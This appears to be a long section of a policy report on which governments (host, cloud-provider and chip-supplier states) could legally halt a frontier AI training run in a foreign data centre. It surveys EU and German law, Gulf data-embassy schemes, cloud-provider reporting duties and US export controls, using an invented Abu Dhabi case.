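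Article 52 is hard to reconcile with that exclusion. It requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", or after the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they will usually know before training ends, and often before it begins, that a model will exceed this amount. According to the legal research service Lexis+, a Commission question-and-answer paper assigns certain duties, including notification, to the development stage.

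The two articles are consistent if Article 52 covers only developers that plan to sell in the EU. Those developers must give notice early, but the Act does not otherwise regulate their unreleased model. A developer with no such plan is not a provider under the Act and owes no notice. If it later released the model in the EU, the duty would arise then, after the training run had ended.

Receiving notice gives the Commission information but no power to halt training. Article 93, as enacted in 2024, lets it request that a provider take steps to comply with the Act, mitigate a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market. A developer that isn't selling in the EU has no model on that market to withdraw. A provider that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

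The power over mitigation might matter if the German run was improving a model already on sale in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the Commission could argue that pausing the training was a suitable mitigation. The developer would reply that the Act is not meant to regulate development, and no court has settled the point. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

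Apollo Research argues that a developer can bring an AI system under the Act by using an unreleased model internally, but is unsure whether this applies when the company uses only a general-purpose model. The argument is even weaker in the invented case because the people using the model are in California.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, some of a host's physical powers. Under the new Article 75a, its officials may enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms, with help from national police if someone obstructs them. But these powers concern AI systems, meaning finished products, when the same corporate group made both the product and the underlying model. They cover premises "of the operator concerned", which may not include a data hall that the developer only rents. Officials may keep a room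 sealed only for as long as the inspection requires. A legislature that wanted inspectors at training sites could copy much of this article, but the article does not authorise halting a training run.

The AI Act does not allow anyone to stop a training run in Germany for a model never sold in the EU. The closest thing to a halt rule in the European system is a voluntary commitment in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers that sign the chapter promise to continue development only if they themselves judge the systemic risks acceptable. Because the code is a way of complying with the Act, it concerns models headed for the EU market.

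### Other law in Europe

German authorities could still try to use other laws. Data-protection authorities can ban the processing of personal data, and training usually involves some. In 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok model, and X agreed to suspend that use. That case was about whose data went into the model. An authority could not use the same power merely because a model had become dangerous, and the developer could often continue training on other data.

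Police law is more promising. German state police laws contain general clauses that let authorities take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety. German courts accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. An official could therefore argue that a credible sign that the model could help someone make biological weapons justified action, even before anyone had misused it. The developer would answer that a model on locked machines endangers nobody yet. Much would depend on the engineer's test result, but German police would have no routine way to learn of it.

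EU law might prevent Germany from going further and passing its own rule for halting training runs. According to the AI Act's first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. A German legislator could reply that the Act does not regulate development, so national law still can, and that national security remains each member state's responsibility. The national security argument is stronger, but it would support a narrow rule about severe dangers better than a general licensing requirement for training.

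The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act focuses on data centres rather than products. When the Commission announced it in April 2025, the aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. That aim has little to do with halting training runs, but the law would be a natural place for a duty to report large ones, because it could apply regardless of where the finished model was sold.

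Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which adopts much of the EU's market law. Regulation 2026/1744 is labelled "Text with EEA relevance", but the label does not itself bind Norway, which has to adopt the AI Act through the EEA Agreement and its own legislation. The Act's exclusion for development would then apply in Norway too. Since 2025, Norway has also required data-centre operators to register with its communications authority, so the government can at least find out who runs a site.

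The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public bodies for testing frontier models, but it tests them by agreement with their developers and cannot order developers to stop training. To stop a training run, ministers might have to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property. They can do this only if an emergency has begun or is about to begin, and the regulations lapse after 30 days at most unless ministers make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they seem very unlikely to use it because of one test result.

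### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

In the Gulf, formal law is a poorer guide to what a government can do. The UAE has governed AI mainly through strategies, charters and rules for particular sectors. Its cybercrime law punishes people who attack or misuse computer systems, but a developer using rented machines is not obviously doing either. Some free zones, such as Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own civil and commercial law, though federal criminal law still applies there. None of these measures provides a procedure for halting a foreign developer's training run on the basis of what the model can do.

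The Emirati leadership may not need a statute to stop a training run. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42 and is the national security adviser, also chairs the council that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to direct its AI policy. He could stop the cluster within minutes by instructing the landlord. But his combined roles make it less certain that he would, because a halt would cost the landlord money and could frighten other tenants, and no independent regulator would be pressing for it. American export conditions may also limit what the Emirati side can do inside the data hall.

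Saudi Arabia has published more guidance on AI, but it is mostly about using AI responsibly. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports that the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority launched a national risk-management framework in July 2026. The framework gives public and private bodies a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks. The authority's earlier guideline on generative AI is non-binding, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

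Neither state appears to have a public body with a mandate to test frontier models during training. The UAE has people who could do some of the work. Its Technology Innovation Institute built the Falcon models, and researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have also trained large models. G42 has published a safety framework with thresholds for biological and cyber risks. But a team that builds models does not necessarily know how to test them for biological-weapons ability, and G42 would be judging its own customer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports that the Saudi cabinet approved the statute of a UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI research and ethics in August 2026, but such work is quite different from testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

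If the San Francisco developer refused to help, either government could stop the machines but would struggle to find out whether stopping them was right.

### Data embassies

A host can also agree in advance to give up some of its powers. A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host accepts that another state's law applies or that the host's own officials may not enter. The law firm Reed Smith dates the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia, which keeps many public records only in digital form and suffered severe cyberattacks in 2007, wanted copies of its most important databases where an invasion or attack at home could not reach them.

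Estonia keeps its own servers in a data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty between the two countries makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search them without Estonia's consent. Estonia controls the data under its own law, much as it controls the files in an ordinary embassy. The countries needed a special treaty because a server room is not a diplomatic mission, and the usual convention on embassies does not clearly cover it.

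Bahrain instead adopted a domestic law in 2018 on cloud services for foreign customers. According to the World Economic Forum, it lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud environments, subject to case-by-case approval. For instance, data in a Bahraini data centre can remain under Swiss law. A host can create such a scheme faster than it can negotiate a treaty with each country.

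Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines the two approaches. The Saudi communications regulator, CST, opened a month-long consultation on the draft on 14 April 2025. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026, and CMS's guide to Saudi AI law also says it had not been enacted. Its provisions show what a host might offer, but they may change. The draft describes three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one.

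Only a foreign government can use a private hub, which it runs under its own law after signing an agreement with Saudi Arabia. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, explains that Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. The San Francisco company could not use a private hub for a commercial run, although the US government could perhaps train its own model in one.

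In an extended hub under the Saudi draft law, a private operator hosts data and services under a foreign state's law, and that state guarantees the operator's compliance. An American cloud provider could run one for American developers if the American and Saudi governments agreed. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reads the draft as applying the rules for private hubs to extended ones unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges unclear. The bilateral agreement would probably have to settle whether Saudi officials could enter the data hall.

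A virtual hub does not need such an agreement for each foreign government. A Saudi-incorporated company runs the data centre, and the law of the customer's home country governs the customer's content. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft law as giving that country's courts and authorities "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content. Saudi Arabia could still act if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against itself or any other state.

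### Whether immunity would block a halt order

Governments designed data embassies for stored data. A backup of Estonia's land register does not become more dangerous if Luxembourg's police stay out of Estonia's server room for a year. The World Economic Forum notes that newer arrangements extend the idea from storage to computing. The host's promise to stay out is much riskier when the computers are training a model, because the model may become more capable every week.

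True diplomatic inviolability is very strong. In April 1984 someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired on demonstrators and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. British police surrounded the building but did not enter. They searched it only after Britain had broken off diplomatic relations and allowed the occupants to leave the country. A data embassy with the same protection would keep the host's inspectors out even if the host had good reason to think a training run inside was dangerous.

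The Saudi draft is less absolute. Officials might treat a dangerous run in a private hub as a national emergency, but the draft's examples of emergencies are closer to a fire than to a test result. Cutting the electricity from outside would avoid the ban on entry, but it would defeat the purpose of the agreement, in which Saudi Arabia would promise to protect the hub's connectivity and resources. International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks a promise out of necessity, but only if the danger is grave and imminent and the state can show that it had no other way to prevent it.

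The host state has more power to act under a virtual hub. A checkpoint is customer content, because the draft's definition includes software and data that a customer stores or processes. But the chips and power supply are not customer content, and the Saudi company that runs them remains subject to Saudi law. Officials could tell that company to stop the job without reading or seizing any content, though the developer would object that this interferes with its processing. They would then probably rely on their reserved right to act against harm to the Kingdom "or any other state". Those words could cover a dangerous model, and the Kingdom would need only a reasonable belief that harm was possible.

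The Council of Ministers could terminate a hub to protect national security, but the hub's legal protections would continue for a period so that customers could move their data. For a virtual hub, that period is at least 120 days. For private and extended hubs, in Al Tamimi & Company's reading, the bilateral agreement would set it. This delay is sensible for a bank's records, but a developer six weeks into a four-month run could use it to finish training or to move the checkpoints to another host.

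The immunity could also help a home state that wanted to stop the run. Under the Saudi draft, foreign courts could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve a customer's content in a virtual hub, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders. An American court could use such orders to keep the developer from deleting its checkpoints and to obtain a copy for testing. O'Connell's list of permitted orders does not include an order to stop processing, but Al Tamimi & Company describes the foreign state's powers more broadly, as oversight, investigation and enforcement. An explicit reference to halt orders in the draft would settle whether they are covered.

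The World Economic Forum's proposed framework for digital embassies (its term for data embassies) recommends independent audits, safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, and perhaps a joint commission to review the results. It also recommends strictly limiting the host's access to data and letting customers use encryption to which no intermediary holds a key. An evaluator working under this framework might find that a model had reached a capability trigger, but the framework does not specify who could then stop the run.

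Importing another country's law helps only if that law contains a power to halt training. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that a Saudi hub could let the EU's AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia. The Act's exclusion for development would then apply there too, including to a model still in training. An extended hub under American law would have a similar weakness, because Saudi Arabia would have given up much of its ordinary authority over the data hall without gaining a clear power to halt training.

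## The provider state: acting through the company that runs the computers

A data embassy can keep the host's officials out of a data hall, but a company still has to run the machines inside. In the invented case, that company is a US cloud provider, whose staff can end the job in Abu Dhabi from an office in the United States. The US government could order the provider to end the job if the San Francisco developer refused to obey a halt order or had lost control of the run. The nationality principle gives it a basis for doing so.

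This route matters more when the developer is foreign. If a French company rented the same cluster, the United States would not be the home state and would have little power over engineers in Paris, but it would still be the provider state.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides control over computing into three levels: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the company that provides the computing, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. A country can be strong on one level and weak on the others. The UAE, for example, has data centres on its territory but relies on American companies to provide the computing and supply the chips.

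### Duties for cloud providers

The idea of using cloud providers to oversee AI developers comes partly from banking. Banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. The US government would set a threshold measured in total computing operations. Above that threshold, a provider would have to verify the customer's identity, keep records, look for fraud, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile. The government could also require the provider to deny access to particular customers.

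Egan and Heim were writing when Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They advised against a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would cost American providers business and push China to find computing elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting, since a provider can shut off a rented chip at any moment, while a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country.

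*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider set of tasks for providers. A provider would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what customers said about their work, and restrict or cut off those who broke the rules. The paper compares providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

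Under such a scheme, the provider in Abu Dhabi would confirm who the developer was and report the expected size of the run before training began, then count the operations during the run. If a halt order came in week six, the provider would end the job, suspend the account and block downloads from its storage. The order should also require the provider to preserve the checkpoints, because cloud contracts often let a provider delete the data of a closed account. These steps would not affect any checkpoint that the developer had already copied to California.

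### What a provider can see

Suppose the developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. It passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 3 days. It passes 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days, and reaches about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90.

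The provider knows how many chips the customer is using because it bills by the chip-hour (216 million over 90 days), and it knows each chip's speed from the specifications. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain. At 30 per cent, the run would pass 10^26 on about day 39, and at 50 per cent, on about day 23. A provider could therefore be wrong by a week or more about when a run crossed a legal threshold, but it would be unlikely to mistake a run of this size for a small one.

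Heim and colleagues think providers can probably also tell what kind of work a customer is doing, mostly from data they already have. Large-scale training tends to keep every chip busy for weeks, while the load from serving users rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of it is inference, which may look like serving users.

The chip-hours measure the scale of a run but, like a host's electricity meter, do not measure what the model can do. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether they ran a particular test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope "confidential computing", which uses protected hardware to process data that the provider cannot read, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets.

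The scale of a training run has also become a less reliable guide to the model's ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In the paper's example, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more computation to run the model. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish that smaller run in about seven hours, and a provider that reported only runs above 10^26 FLOP would not report it.

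So a provider's records cannot show on their own whether the trigger has been met. They are better evidence of whether a developer has obeyed a halt order, because use of the cluster should then fall to nearly nothing and stay there. If the developer moved the run to another provider, that provider might notice a very large new job from the developer.

### Splitting the run, or owning the machines

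A developer could spread the run over several providers so that none of them saw all of it. If four providers each supplied 25,000 chips, each would count about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. None would have to report under a 10^26 rule, although the whole run would be about three times the threshold. This would make training technically harder, because the four clusters would have to keep exchanging model updates over long-distance links. It is easier to split the run by stage, doing the first stage of training with one provider and then moving the checkpoint to another for reinforcement learning.

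Egan and Heim recognised this problem and wanted providers to cooperate with each other and with the government to detect evasion. Competitors may worry that sharing information about customers would violate antitrust law, so Egan and Heim also asked the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. A simpler rule would require the developer to declare the whole run and name every provider, and the government would check the declaration against the providers' reports.

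The scheme loses much of its value when the developer owns the machines, because no separate provider can then count the operations or carry out a halt order against the developer's wishes. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company uses internally, so that the company could not avoid those duties by declining to class itself as a customer. But the company would then be reporting on itself.

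Many leading developers fall between these cases. Google trains on its own cloud, and Anthropic has close commercial ties to both Amazon and Google. A provider that has invested in a developer loses money as both a supplier and an investor if it halts the developer's run, so a government would want penalties for the provider as well as the developer.

### How much foreign computing American companies run

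A provider state's authority depends on how many data centres its companies operate abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed estimate in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and then checking the sources by hand, and found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The projects, which include both planned and existing data centres, have a recorded value of $360 billion.

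Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power. A $10 billion campus therefore counted for a thousand times as much as a $10 million server room. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment.

| Operator | All projects | Value of all projects | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
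|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (not American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The last row is the main weakness. More than half of the projects, with 36 per cent of the value, have no identified operator, partly because planned data centres often have not announced one. The American share of value could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84 per cent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had about 75 per cent of the value, but the unknown operators may not resemble the known ones.

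Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, they find that the US government may have legal power over about 76 per cent. The same method gives 80 per cent for AI data centres. Both figures depend on rough assumptions. A dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries, and the researchers note that data on China is scarce, so the American share may be too high.

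The broad meaning of "operator" also complicates a halt order. The researchers counted companies that ran data centres as well as those that provided cloud services. Their starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space, power and network connections to customers that bring their own computers. The US government could order Equinix to cut off a tenant, but Equinix would know much less about a training run than Amazon or Microsoft would.

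The data also predate the Abu Dhabi campus. Richardson and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026, with the same 775 projects and 48 per cent figure. Newer evidence suggests that local operators may be taking a larger share in some places. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) had counted, by June 2026, 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of what it calls AI factories, often with the national telecoms company as its partner. If that company runs the machines, the provider state and the host state are the same, and the United States has only its power over the chips.

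China is also a provider state, but on a smaller scale. Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by value, in eight countries, and were concentrated in Africa and South Asia. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries. Five countries, including Saudi Arabia and Norway, had both. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had over $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so neither the American nor the Chinese government could count on a cloud company to halt a run at those projects.

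### Emails in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

American courts have already considered whether the government can make a company act on a computer in another country. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, which it kept in Dublin, although its staff could retrieve them from the United States. The government argued that nobody would need to leave the country to comply, while Microsoft argued that the search would take place in Ireland.

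A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016, because Congress had not made the statute apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law in March and the justices declared the case moot in April. They never decided whether an employee in the United States who operates a foreign server is acting in the United States or abroad. The same question would arise if a cloud provider's engineer ended the Abu Dhabi job from Virginia.

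The new law was the CLOUD Act, which is still in force. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose customer data in its possession, custody or control when investigators have the proper legal order, even if the data is in another country. The underlying statute covers companies that sell storage or computer processing to the public, so investigators could probably use it to obtain the San Francisco developer's usage records, and perhaps its checkpoints.

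The CLOUD Act would be of limited use against a dangerous training run. Investigators generally need a warrant for stored content, which means showing probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime, and training a dangerous model is not in itself a crime. If the developer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only an unreadable file. The act also gives nobody the power to make a provider end a customer's job, because it concerns preserving and disclosing data.

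### Proposals to make providers check and report

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule much like Egan and Heim's scheme. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The rule would have let the department restrict foreign customers' access to US cloud services if they used them for such activity.

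The department had not finalized this rule either when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training. Trump's earlier order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, but that order does not bind providers until the department issues a final rule.

The proposal would not have covered the invented case, because the San Francisco developer is not a foreign customer. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the duties to domestic customers with very large runs. Their recommendation also matters for foreign data centres, because a US company that trains in Abu Dhabi is still a domestic customer of a US cloud provider.

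The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the US Congress, has the same gap. It would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use, through the internet or a cloud service, of a chip or other item under US export jurisdiction. The department could do so if the Secretary of Commerce determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An official could try to treat a capability trigger as evidence of such a risk. If the French developer's model reached the trigger in Abu Dhabi, the Secretary could find a serious risk and forbid the provider to continue the service.

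For the San Francisco developer, the result would depend on who was using the cluster. The developer's American engineers are not foreign persons, but a colleague on a temporary work visa or a subsidiary incorporated in the UAE would be one.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill from December 2025. Neither has become law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a 3 December Politico report that the committee's chair now supports adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the year-end defence package. This makes such legislation more likely to pass, though the group may not include this bill.

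The Cloud Security Act, a weaker measure from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This might encourage a cautious provider to report, but a provider that wanted to keep a large customer could stay silent.

Sanctions are the strongest existing way to make American providers stop serving a foreign developer. If the US Treasury put the French company on its list of blocked persons, every American cloud provider would have to cut it off, wherever the computers were. But the president would first have to declare a national emergency that covered dangerous training, or fit the case under an existing emergency. The main sanctions statute deals with foreign threats and foreign property interests, so it would be poorly suited to stopping a developer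 in San Francisco.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad are a real-world test of these ideas. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The Wall Street Journal had described a smaller case that June, in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data for a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It first signed the contract through a Singaporean subsidiary, and later set up a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors.

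A basic identity check might have shown only that the customer was a local company. To find the Chinese developer, the data centre would have had to ask who ultimately owned that company and who was using the servers. Carrying the data by hand also avoided a very large network transfer that someone might have noticed. But the developer could not hide its use of the chips from whoever ran the servers.

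The rentals were generally lawful at the time. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia even though shipping the same chips to it in China required a licence.

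The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that loophole on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must check for indirect ownership, which should catch an arrangement like the Malaysian one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees.

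The threshold for "significant" is low compared with a frontier training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that many would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The rule also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder for a customer to stay below the threshold by splitting its work between buildings.

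The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving a Chinese developer above the threshold. Its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. According to the Bureau, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threatens a Malaysian company's next order of chips, but that might not be enough to stop a run already under way.

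In most of these cases the United States was not the provider state, because the operators were local. The Bureau therefore attached the rule to the chips, so that it applies to a Malaysian operator as well as an American one. The rule would not stop the San Francisco developer in Abu Dhabi, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A run by an American or French company can reach any capability trigger without needing a licence under the rule.

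### The host's objection

The UAE might object that by giving an order to the cloud provider, the United States was exercising its power in Abu Dhabi. Ireland made a related point during the Microsoft case. It told the US appeals court that it had not given up its sovereignty over the data in Dublin, and that it would consider a request under the two countries' treaty for sharing evidence. Ireland was willing to help with the investigation but objected to the method.

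The objection to a halt order would be stronger, because stopping a cluster has visible effects in the host country. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it, though those sanctions did not apply in India. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A customer whose cluster was stopped in the Emirates could likewise sue there, and the court could order the cloud provider to turn the cluster back on.

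American cloud companies know that foreign customers worry about this. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. An order to stop one training run in Germany would be much narrower, but a provider that had made such a promise might still feel obliged to fight it, and the run could finish before a two-month court case did.

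These companies also sell "sovereign" clouds, and a provider state's power over them depends on how they are set up. In one version, the American company still runs the computers while the customer keeps the encryption keys outside its cloud. The company may be unable to read a checkpoint, but it can still end the job. In another version, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. The US government could order the American supplier to stop providing updates and technical help, but the run might continue for weeks without them.

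One reply to the sovereignty objection is that providers should report to the customer's own government. An American provider that saw the French developer pass a threshold in Abu Dhabi would tell the French government rather than the U.S. government. The French government has the most power over the developer's staff and any copies of the checkpoints in Paris. This arrangement would also ease the suspicion that the United States was using its cloud companies to watch competitors of American AI firms.

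If the French developer planned to sell its model in the EU, officials could also check its notice under the AI Act against the independent count in a provider's report. They cannot easily do this now for a run outside Europe.

This reply works less well when the provider state does not trust the developer's government. The United States would be very unlikely to agree that an American cloud company should tell only Beijing about a large Chinese run. The reply also leaves out the UAE, which would learn nothing about a dangerous run on its own territory unless France told it. Sending the same report to the home state and the host state would include the UAE, but it would give two governments commercially sensitive information. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims over American operators with the host countries in any case.

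A provider state also can't use this power too often, because customers who fear an American halt order can rent from someone else. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless other governments adopt similar rules.

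## The chip-supplier state: export conditions on the data centre

A developer that avoids American cloud providers will probably still train on American chips, and US export law can apply to those chips wherever they are. The chips in Abu Dhabi may never have been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them, and other firms often assemble the servers in Asia or Mexico. The foreign direct product rule still covers them, because it treats certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment as subject to US export controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the version of the rule for advanced chips applies to shipments to any country.

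The controls still apply after delivery, and an owner may need a licence to send a chip to another country or transfer it within the same one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) defines a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user. A data centre can therefore make a transfer without moving any chips, for example by starting to train models for a Chinese company on chips it bought to serve local customers.

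When a buyer needs a licence, the government can attach conditions to it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) reports that the department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". With 35,000 chips, a company could do a large training run. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

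Other governments have sometimes rejected the claim that American law applies to goods because of the technology in them. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the grounds that they had made it with American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and Britain and France ordered companies to carry out their contracts. The United States dropped the measures within five months. The owner of an AI data centre has more reason to comply, because it will usually want more chips from the same supplier.

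### The AI Diffusion Rule and the headquarters test

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists the main exceptions, which included sales to 18 allies and partners, and small shipments to most other countries. Approved companies from the United States and certain allied countries could also get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. The UAE was not among the 18, so it faced limits on how many chips it could receive and conditions on how it used them.

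The rule's control on model weights was the part most relevant to a halt order. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad. Once the run in Abu Dhabi had passed that threshold, the developer might have needed a US licence to move its checkpoints to another country. This could have made an interrupted run harder to resume elsewhere, though it would not have stopped the computation.

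The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not completed the notifications required for the non-enforcement policy to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The Bureau formally rescinded the rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026.

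Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters were unsure whether the Bureau of Industry and Security still enforced this requirement after May 2025. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the Bureau did.

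A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the requirement just by buying chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The test is less clear for joint ventures. Companies have asked whether a business can have more than one ultimate parent, and Baker McKenzie points out that the guidance does not cover this.

The test does not restrain the San Francisco developer, and the November 2026 rule on remote access gives American buyers an advantage. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters if the supplier reports the transaction.

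If the run takes place in Germany, the US government may have no licence to attach conditions to. The Bureau generally does not require a licence for advanced chips going to Germany, unless the buyer or the use falls under a specific restriction such as the headquarters test.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

Until July 2026, companies needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE. The Bureau then exempted a list of approved buyers in a rule that took effect on 10 July, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

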